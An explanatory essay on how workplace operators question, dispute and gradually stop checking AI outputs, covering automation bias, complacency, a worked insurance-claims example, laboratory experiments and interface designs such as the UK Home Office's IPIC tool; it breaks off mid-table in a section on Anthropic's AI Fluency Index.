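# How people question, dispute and stop disputing AI outputs at work

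## Ways to question an AI output, and why oversight relies on them

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system produces and step in when an output is wrong or harmful. It is now part of ordinary work in hospitals, courts, public agencies, software teams and support desks, where an AI system drafts, ranks or recommends and an employee decides whether to accept the result. These employees are operators, people whose jobs include using, approving or reviewing the outputs of an AI system. Operators can usually reject an output, correct it, ask about it or compare it with other evidence. Many do these things less often over time, some because they have learned that the system is reliable and others because they have stopped checking. The difference matters to employers and regulators, who count on operators to catch the errors that remain after testing. The EU's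 AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### One claim, from display to decision

An insurance reviewer is a typical operator. Suppose a policyholder claims €3,100 after a pipe bursts. An AI system processes the claim form, the policy, the photographs and the plumber's invoice. It recommends paying €2,400 and refusing the €700 claimed for the floor, on the grounds that the floor damage is old. The reviewer sees this recommendation on screen with a short explanation.

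The quickest response is to accept the output, in which case the payment goes out as recommended. The reviewer can also edit the output, either to correct its substance, by raising the payment to €3,100, or just to fix a clumsy sentence in the letter to the policyholder.

Before deciding, she can query the recommendation, which means asking for reasons, evidence or clarification. For example, she can ask why the floor counts as old damage. She can also check the recommendation by comparing it with evidence outside the output, such as the photographs or what the plumber says on the phone. A query can't replace a check, because an answer from the same system may repeat the system's mistake.

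If she disagrees, she can reject the recommendation and leave the claim undecided, or override it with her own decision. If the system carries out several steps by itself, such as requesting documents and scheduling the payment, she can interrupt it before it finishes. She can also escalate the claim to a senior colleague. As a last resort, she can switch the system off.

A dispute is any recorded act against an output. The table shows which of the reviewer's acts count as disputes and what each act leaves in the usage log, the time-stamped record of what the system showed and what the operator did.

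| Act | Is it a dispute? | What the usage log typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No | The click and its time |
| Edit | Yes, if it corrects the substance | The old and new versions, if the system keeps both |
| Query | No | The question, if she put it to the system; nothing if she asked a colleague |
| Check | No | At most, which files she opened |
| Reject or override | Yes | The decision, sometimes with a reason |
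| Interrupt | Yes | The step at which she stopped the process |
| Escalate | Yes, unless it is a routine referral | The transfer to another person |
| Switch off | It is aimed at the whole system | A changed setting, then no further outputs |

Reading, doubting and comparing happen largely in the reviewer's head. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how little of this is logged. In it, 36 people wrote small Python functions with a coding agent, which sometimes delivered code with a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

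Participants spent about 62% of the time without typing when they caught the defect, and about 43% when they missed it. Those who caught it also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two groups. Those who caught the defect were most likely studying the code when they weren't typing, although a pause for a phone call would look the same in a log, and some of the extra minutes must have gone into the repair. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they evaluated the work), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to evaluate it) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the defect).

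### Levels of intervention

A reviewer's interventions range from a single click to a change in how the system handles claims. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions in case-by-case decisions, such as insurance reimbursement, by the mental effort they take. At level 1 the reviewer rejects a decision and lets the system resume once new information arrives. At level 2 she rejects or modifies the decision for the current case. At level 3 she changes the data, a threshold or a rule for that case, for example the age at which a floor counts as worn out. At level 4 she makes such a change to find out what it does. At level 5 she extends the change to certain types of future case, and at level 6 to several interdependent cases, where she must watch for side effects. The order is a proposal that Herrmann derived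 from a psychological theory of planning and did not test on users.

Herrmann also distinguishes an intervention, which is temporary, from an emergency stop. Some truck drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it on again. When stopping a system is disruptive, people tend to let it run. An insurer that gives its reviewers only "approve" and "shut down" can therefore expect them to approve often. Shutting down is still appropriate when the fault lies in the system as a whole. For that situation, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends "stop-the-line" authority in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), so that operators can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

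Other people in the company oversee the same system less directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and handling exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight by people who can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight by people who enforce rules and contracts. One person can hold two roles. The reviewer uses the recommendation to settle a claim and also oversees, in real time, the system that made it.

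Escalation and the accumulated record of disputes connect these layers. If nearly all users make the same correction, Herrmann argues, someone should reconfigure the system. The EDPS goes further and considers a system that needs frequent human intervention unfit for deployment until its makers have fixed it. The people who could repair the system learn about the fault from operators who object. If reviewers put up with a bad rule about floors, or correct it outside the system, those people don't hear about it.

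### The operator's dispute and the claimant's appeal

The policyholder can also object by appealing, which means complaining to the insurer, going to an ombudsman or suing. She appeals after the decision, from outside the company, and about a single case whose facts she knows and in which she has money at stake. The reviewer handles many claims, checks each one before the decision takes effect, and usually has nothing of her own to lose if it goes wrong.

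Research on "contestability" mostly concerns appeals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a decision subject, the person about whom the system decides, enough information to demand that the institution revoke the decision. They distinguish it from recourse, which helps the person get a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) draws on a definition of contestable AI that requires a "procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers". *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) describes a process that gives the person an explanation and a way to have the decision reviewed, either inside the organisation or by an outside body such as a court. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of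 public defenders in the United States, offers a broader scheme that sorts contestation by who contests, what they contest and when. It includes a system's users as one group, alongside developers, decision subjects and their representatives.

Findings about appeals cannot be assumed to apply to operators without further evidence. An explanation that helps a policyholder write a complaint may not help much when a reviewer has four minutes per claim. Appeals also cannot replace disputes, because a policyholder has a reason to complain about receiving €700 too little but not about receiving €700 too much. The reviewer is responsible for catching the overpayment before the money leaves the company.

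### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that it is the only psychological bias the Act names. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when the reviewer refuses to pay for the floor although the photographs show fresh damage. In an error of omission, she misses a problem, such as an invoice the policyholder already used for an earlier claim, because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes discounting contradictory information. Under that definition, a reviewer also shows automation bias if she studies the photographs and still follows the system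 when they contradict it.

Complacency is checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. It concerns how much the operator checks, while automation bias concerns what she bases her decision on. A complacent reviewer may make no bad decisions for weeks if the system happens to make no mistakes in that time. Light checking is not always complacent. A reviewer who only glances at €40 claims from a system that is almost always right may be checking as much as she should.

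Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found complacency where operators had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for attention, and automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays the central part in both. In the duplicate invoice example, the claim is paid and the log entry is the same whether a reviewer never opens the old file because she is busy or takes the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

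### Error rate, catch rate and false-dispute rate

Whether disputing AI outputs helps depends on which outputs operators dispute. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that operators dispute, and the false-dispute rate is the share of correct outputs that they dispute.

Suppose the insurer's system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer who disputes 30 of those 50 has a catch rate of 60%. If she also disputes 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, her false-dispute rate is 4%. Her dispute rate, the share of all outputs shown to her that she disputes, is 6.8%. A colleague with the same dispute rate may have disputed 4 wrong recommendations and 64 correct ones. That is a catch rate of 8%, roughly what he would have achieved by disputing 68 recommendations at random.

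This way of counting comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Counting this way is possible only if somebody can establish which outputs were wrong. That is easy for a duplicate invoice, but Laux and Ruschemeier warn that for many other decisions, identifying the true outcome will be difficult or even impossible. The EDPS suggests override frequency and error detection rate as indicators of oversight. An organisation can read override frequency from its logs, but it can compute the error detection rate only if it knows where the errors were.

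An operator who accepts every output has a catch rate and a false-dispute rate of zero. One who disputes every output has a rate of 100% on both, so the catch rate alone looks perfect. Both operators respond to wrong outputs the same way they respond to correct ones, so nobody can learn anything about an output's quality from their decisions.

If reviewers accept every output, the insurer has effectively automated its claims department. The EDPS likewise concludes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system made it. If reviewers dismiss every output, they may still decide claims well by themselves, but the insurer is paying for a system that contributes nothing.

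In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described these failures as misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, and disuse, which false alarms often cause. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), an operator who lacks a sound mental model of the AI defaults to either automation bias or algorithm aversion, the unwarranted distrust of a system that performs well. That division seems too stark, because the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 39% of the hidden defects, which fits neither extreme.

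### The person who can and will disagree

Oversight adds something only if operators dispute wrong outputs more often than correct ones. The most demanding form that Gaube and colleagues describe, synergy, requires people to intervene on errors and leave sound outputs alone well enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone. All of this assumes that the operator can and will disagree when the output is wrong.

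Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the assumption that an overseer can and will act into four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that her action changes the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and what would help. She needs self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and follow through with it. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. The first three conditions cover whether she can act, and the fourth covers whether she will. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three together also make her morally responsible for the outcome. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

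Queries and checks give the reviewer epistemic access, which is one condition for oversight. Her disputes serve another, causal power, but only if they have an effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. An override that a nightly update reverses would also be a pseudo-option.

Working conditions can discourage staff from using their authority to override an automated output. The EDPS describes a profiling algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments,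 staff could in theory override the automated debt notices. They worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review.

Self-control is the least obvious of the four conditions, because an operator can lose it even when nobody is pressuring her and all the controls work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight becomes ineffective, whatever that person intended.

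## How experience with a mostly correct system reduces checking

The overseer of the vehicle fleet stops paying attention without deciding to, but other operators check less on purpose because the system has been right so often that checking seems a waste of time. People normally use past performance to decide how closely to watch a colleague or a machine, and psychologists call trust formed this way learned trust. It can be justified, but it can also lead an operator to check less than the work requires.

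### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss she avoids by finding it, and c is the burden of the check, mostly her time.

Suppose a wrong recommendation costs the insurer €500, a check finds 80% of errors, and each check takes €4 worth of the reviewer's time. Checking saves money if the error rate p is above 4 / (0.8 × 500), which is 1%. At the 5% error rate in the earlier example, a check saves €20 on average and costs €4.

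The reviewer doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it. Suppose she starts with no idea and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing n correct outputs in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Weighting each possible rate by that chance and taking the average gives her estimate:

p = ∫e(1 − e)ⁿ de / ∫(1 − e)ⁿ de = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

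After n outputs with k errors, she estimates the chance that the next output is wrong as (k + 1)/(n + 2). If she finds no errors, her estimate falls from 50% before the first output to 10% after 8 and 1% after 98. At 1%, checking gains her nothing on average, and after one more correct output she stops. Each error she finds before then extends her checking by 100 outputs.

The stopping point depends heavily on the other three quantities.

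| Situation | Checking pays while p is above | She stops after this many correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 99 |
| A busy day doubles the cost of a check to €8 | 2% | 49 |
| Her checks find only 40% of errors | 2% | 49 |
| An error costs €5,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
| She counts only €50 of the €500, because the rest is the insurer's problem | 10% | 9 |

A reviewer can also stop checking too early by chance. If the true error rate is 2%, checking is still worthwhile, but about one reviewer in seven would see 99 correct outputs in a row and stop.

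The rule treats c as a known amount, which is doubtful for the long texts that language models write. A reviewer searching old files for a duplicate invoice is done after going through the files, but checking a three-page letter has no such end point. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering whose article Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, observes that people generally know when something they are writing is finished. It is less obvious when to stop checking a text, because the checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take.

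Experiments on generative AI also suggest that the effort of checking affects whether people do it. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them service employees, on people who leave AI-generated text unverified. Le and Kunz attribute this mainly to a lack of accountability for monitoring the output. Complex tasks and heavy workloads, which both make checking harder, strengthened the effect of low accountability. Le and Kunz define complacency as intentional neglect, which covers an operator who weighs the effort of checking but not one who believes she is still checking.

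### Errors that look like successes

Once the reviewer stops checking, she no longer finds out which outputs are wrong. A wrong recommendation goes through, the insurer pays, and the case closes just as it would after a correct one. If she counts each of these cases as another success, her estimate keeps falling even though she has gathered no evidence since the 99th output. After 900 unchecked outputs, it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

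Suppose an update then raises the system's error rate to 5%. Checking would again save the insurer €16 per claim after costs, but the reviewer has no way of noticing the change. Complaints will reveal only some of the errors, because policyholders rarely report overpayments.

The same flaw affects the outputs she does check, because her checks miss one error in five. To allow for this, she should keep checking for 124 outputs instead of 99.

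The rule fails here because it counts only a check's value in finding an error in the current output. The operator also learns from a check whether the next outputs need checking, which is a reason to keep making some checks even when p is below the threshold. Checking one claim in 20 would cost the insurer €200 per 1,000 claims. After the update, the reviewer would find her first error after about 500 claims on average, which is slow, but she would never find it without checking.

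Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the decline in checking as a feedback loop. Correct advice raises trust, and people who trust the system put less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, that reinforces the habit. When the operator notices a failure, a second loop starts in the opposite direction, which the researchers expected to be much stronger than the first.

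### Experiments with aids that fail

The first evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whatever the reliability.

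This last result fits the rule, since people with nothing else to do lose little by checking. The result for constant reliability fits less well. If the routine is constantly poor, p is high and people should keep watching it, yet Parasuraman and colleagues link complacency to constant reliability at both levels. Perhaps people relax when a system is predictable, even if it isn't very good.

Manzey's group in Berlin built a task that records every check participants make, because detection rates alone don't show what they looked at. Participants supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, and when a fault occurs, an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. To check it, they have to click on tanks, flow meters and history graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four of these readings to verify, and the log shows whether a participant opened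 all the ones she needed before accepting the diagnosis.

In two 2008 experiments with this type of task, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Manzey and colleagues report that most of them had not verified it properly, and that people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to skip verification.

Manzey and colleagues then tested the effect of experience directly, with 88 engineering students. Half of them received a wrong first diagnosis. All then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others.

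The number of correct diagnoses students saw before the wrong one made no significant difference. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and five did so after 20. This result is compatible with learned trust, because the rule predicts it if errors are serious enough. After 5 correct outputs p is about 14%, and after 20 it is still 4.5%, well above the 1% at which the insurance reviewer stops. Manzey and colleagues also caution that their sessions lasted only a couple of hours, while the same process takes months or years at work.

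After an early failure, the students' trust ratings recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed almost complete. An employer who asks reviewers how much they trust the system may therefore learn little about how much they check it.

A failure can also make people more careful about only that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced the alarm missing a fault, and others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses relied less on the alarm afterwards and made fewer errors of omission, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. People seem to judge the reliability of each function of a system separately. A reviewer who catches the AI misreading an invoice may start to check the amounts but still trust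 its judgement about old floors.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The Berlin results suggest an exception when practice includes the same kind of failure the operator will later need to catch.

### How little checking is too little

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that the operator looked less often.

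The objection affects how to interpret a decline in checking. In an earlier experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues counted how many of the readings relevant to a diagnosis participants opened, and how many of the smaller set needed to verify it. As the session went on, participants opened fewer of the relevant readings but still opened more than 90% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as learning to check efficiently. A manager who saw only the total number of readings opened might conclude that the participants had become careless.

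The optimal rate of checking is difficult to find in practice. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way. In the insurance example, by contrast, a more reliable system justifies fewer checks. The optimum depends on which costs the researcher includes, so any judgment that people are complacent depends on that choice too.

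An operator can also follow the rule and still be complacent. The reviewer whose estimate of the error rate has drifted down to 0.1% is right, given that estimate, to stop checking. But if the true rate is 5%, she is checking far less than that rate and the stakes warrant.

### Habituation and rare errors

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. It involves no choice, unlike the poorly informed decisions described so far. People who move next to a railway line, for example, soon stop noticing the trains. The response usually recovers if the signal stops for a while, and a new signal can still produce it at full strength, which is how psychologists distinguish habituation from tiredness. Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning and occurs even in animals with very basic nervous systems.

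At work, habituation mostly affects warnings and prompts. If the claims system displays "Please verify before approving" above every recommendation, the reviewer reads the message on the first day. After a few hundred claims she clicks past it, though she would still agree that verifying is important. Alert fatigue in hospitals is the best-known case.

Checks can become just as automatic. In the experiment with 56 students, 18 participants accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the readings needed to detect the error. Participants who noticed the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

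In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. Eleven had accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of these had skipped necessary readings, and five had opened them all. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one participant knew about the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

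Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They attribute it to a withdrawal of attention, but did not test whether attention recovers after a break, as it does with habituation. Whatever the cause, the check still takes the operator just as much time and effort, while d, the chance of finding an error, falls. The problem would not appear in a usage log that records which files a reviewer opened.

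Watching for rare events is also difficult in itself. Detection tends to get worse the longer a person keeps watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Grier and colleagues (2003) argue that this work takes real effort, though psychologists traditionally thought of it as tedious but undemanding. They note that in typical laboratory studies of vigilance, only 2% to 5% of events are ones people need to detect, and that the share may be even lower at work. The insurance system's 5% error rate is at the upper end of that range.

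People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are actively searching for it. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed targets much more often when they were rare. Haste may explain some of these misses, because later work found that searchers can catch their own mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last response.

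*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports much larger differences in a game where players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. For the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the rate was 27%. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff concludes that searchers are highly sensitive to how often each target appears. In mammography, his example, about one examination in 100 shows cancer, but any particular marker of cancer can be ten times rarer.

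An overall error rate can therefore hide large differences between types of error. If the claims system misjudges floors in 3% of cases and overlooks a duplicate invoice in 0.1%, a reviewer may become good at catching the first error and hardly ever notice the second. Rarity also affects whether checking is worthwhile. If the reviewer found only 27% of errors, checking would be worthwhile only while p was above about 3%, instead of 1%.

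If reviewers caught errors at the rates in the game, the insurer would still be better off with the more accurate system. A system with a 5% error rate would leave about 4 errors per 1,000 outputs undetected, and one with a 0.15% error rate would leave about 1. But the insurer would be mistaken to assume that its reviewers still catch 92% of errors.

### Operators who give AI advice too little weight

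Some operators have the opposite problem and rely too little on a good system. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, describes two experiments on this in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. In one, more than 225 radiologists worked with an AI tool trained on roughly a quarter of a million X-rays. The tool alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by following it. But on average, having the tool did not change their accuracy.

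The radiologists' assessments moved towards the tool's output. They became more accurate when the tool was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient did not have the condition. When it was uncertain, they were less accurate than without the tool. Moehring identifies two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than its accuracy justified, which he calls AI neglect. They also treated its assessment as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

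Here is an example of the second mistake. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a certain shadow is three times as likely to appear in patients who have it as in those who don't. Seeing the shadow raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, the flag adds no new evidence, so the probability is still 25%. A radiologist who treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9:9, or 50%.

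In the other experiment, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Here the main cause was overconfidence, because the fact-checkers behaved as if their own information was more accurate than it was. Operators like these have a high false-dispute rate, and encouraging them to question the AI more often would probably make their decisions worse. Both experiments used AI that classifies cases. Moehring points out that the best use of generative AI is harder to determine because there is no comparable benchmark for it.

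People can also have expectations about AI before they have used a particular tool. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so checking the mark took almost no effort.

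The teachers deferred more to the algorithm than to a colleague, but only when the proposed mark was too harsh. In those cases, their own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.59 points if the proposal was labelled as the algorithm's and 1.39 if it was labelled as a colleague's. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

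The reason for this effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to a belief that the algorithm was more competent, but in their descriptive results, teachers rated the algorithm below the human colleague in both versions. They asked for these ratings only after the teachers had given their marks, and they treat the explanation as suggestive.

The effort of checking cannot explain the result, since the teachers only had to count the correct answers. A long run of correct outputs cannot explain it either, because each teacher judged a single exercise.

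## How the interface and the AI's replies discourage disputes

In the Greek experiment, a teacher who disagreed with the proposed mark only had to give a different one. At work, disagreeing often takes more steps than agreeing. A reviewer who finds an error still has to act on it, and a dispute button doesn't shorten the remaining steps. If she questions the AI first, its reply may also leave her less able to judge the output.

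### Accepting and disputing on one screen

Suppose the insurer's screen has two buttons of equal size, "Approve" and "Override". The reviewer has looked at the photographs and thinks the floor damage is fresh. The table gives plausible times for what she has to do next.

| Step | Approve | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Click the button | 1 second | 1 second |
| Pick a reason from a list | – | 10 seconds |
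| Write an explanation | – | 90 seconds |
| Enter the right amount | – | 15 seconds |
| Correct the letter to the policyholder | – | 60 seconds |
| Confirm | – | 4 seconds |
| Total | 1 second | 180 seconds |

If a four-minute check costs €4, a three-minute override costs €3 and an approval about 2 cents. The insurer should be willing to pay €3 to avoid a €500 error, but the reviewer may be less willing to spend the three minutes if her manager counts closed claims. At four minutes per claim, she closes 120 in an eight-hour day. If she disputes 6.8% of them, as in the earlier example, the eight overrides take 24 minutes, enough time for six more claims.

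The extra effort also affects which errors she disputes. If she counts only a tenth of any loss, as in the earlier table, a €20 error is worth €2 to her, less than the cost of the override, so she doesn't dispute it. She doesn't act on vague doubts for the same reason, since a 5% suspicion of a €500 error is worth €25 to the insurer but only €2.50 to her.

The people who maintain the system need reviewers' explanations to find faulty rules. If the insurer removes the explanation field, it will probably get more disputes but learn less from each. It could also require a reason for approvals, but a reviewer who approves more than 100 claims a day would soon paste in the same sentence for each one.

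### The Home Office casework tool

The UK Home Office, which runs the country's immigration system, uses a tool with this kind of imbalance. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends which cases officials should act on next and what action to consider. It has been in use since 2019–20, according to Eastern Eye (2024). The Home Office says the tool runs on rules written in-house and was not trained on data, so it is simpler than most systems called AI.

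Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials had to explain their decision if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. The website EIN, citing the *Guardian*, adds that they had to tick boxes for their reasons.

Officials also had less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. Privacy International regards this as another push towards accepting. But it could have the opposite effect, since an official may reject more freely if she knows she has longer to reverse the decision.

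The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation also has no effect until staff enter the action in a separate casework system. An official who accepts in one click may therefore have more work to do afterwards than one who rejects, and counting only the steps on IPIC's own screen would leave out that work.

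In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* objects to the "design nudges" in IPIC and says the tagging tool lets reviewers only accept or reject a recommendation. The Home Office used the tagging tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

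Little seems to have changed since then. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists no outcome, and neither the ICO nor the Home Office appears to have announced a ruling or a redesign. Chiusi still listed IPIC among the Home Office's tools in *Automated Discrimination* (October 2026) and called it opaque.

The documents show that rejecting the tool's output takes longer than accepting it, but not whether this leads officials to accept more often. To find out, the Home Office would have to compare acceptance rates with and without the explanation requirement.

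### Defaults, batches and prompts

A default determines what happens if the operator does nothing. If the claims system pays every claim at 6 p.m. unless the reviewer stops it, accepting a claim takes her no time. If the system holds every claim until she approves it, no error gets through without her seeing the claim, but the queue grows and the pressure to clear it increases.

Batch approval also discourages disputes. Suppose the reviewer can select 40 claims and click "Approve all". At a 5% error rate, a batch contains two wrong recommendations on average, and 87% of batches contain at least one. To dispute one, she has to open the list, find the claim and process it separately. Batches save her time only because she doesn't open the claims, so each claim she examines reduces the saving.

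Approving small claims in batches can still make sense. If an error can cost at most €40, having the reviewer check each claim for €4 saves money only when the error rate is above 12.5%. At a 5% error rate, the insurer loses less by approving these claims together.

Prompts can interrupt a routine of quick approvals, but people get used to frequent prompts and pay less attention to them. If a reviewer handles 120 claims in a day, six of them wrong, and every claim carries a warning, only one warning in 20 marks an error. If the system instead warns her about only 12 claims, three of them wrong, one warning in four marks an error, which gives her a reason to keep reading them. However, the other three errors are among the 108 claims without a warning, and she may take the missing warning as a sign that those claims are fine. The same trade-off arises with coding tools that ask for permission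 before running a command.

### Missing evidence and missing channels

The reviewer can't dispute much if the screen shows only the AI's conclusion that the floor damage is old. She needs the photographs to find the error, and again to justify the override on the form. If they are in another system that takes a minute to open, both steps take longer.

Some operators have no working way to report an error. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes a similar case, though it involved inaccurate watchlist records, not AI recommendations. Before the Home Office introduced a new system called Helios in October 2024, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had no dedicated system for reporting mistakes. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of their reports,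 which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong.

In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer make the corrections. The Home Office acknowledged that others may not have reported errors because they did not know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026, border officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

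The watchlist received so few reports in its first year that it seemed far more accurate than it was. Some of the errors may have been new, but the number of removals suggests that most of the reports were justified.

### Outputs that look finished

How an output looks may also affect whether people question it. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, looked for signs of this in its AI Fluency Index. It analysed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations in which users exchanged several messages with the model. The conversations took place during one week in January 2026, although a footnote gives the year as 2025.

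Anthropic started from a list of 24 behaviours that it considers part of using AI well, which Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. Only 11 can be observed in a chat. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each of the 11 as present or absent in a conversation.

In 1,209 conversations (12.3%), Claude produced an "artifact" such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations but evaluated the results less.

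| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Providing examples | +13.4 points |
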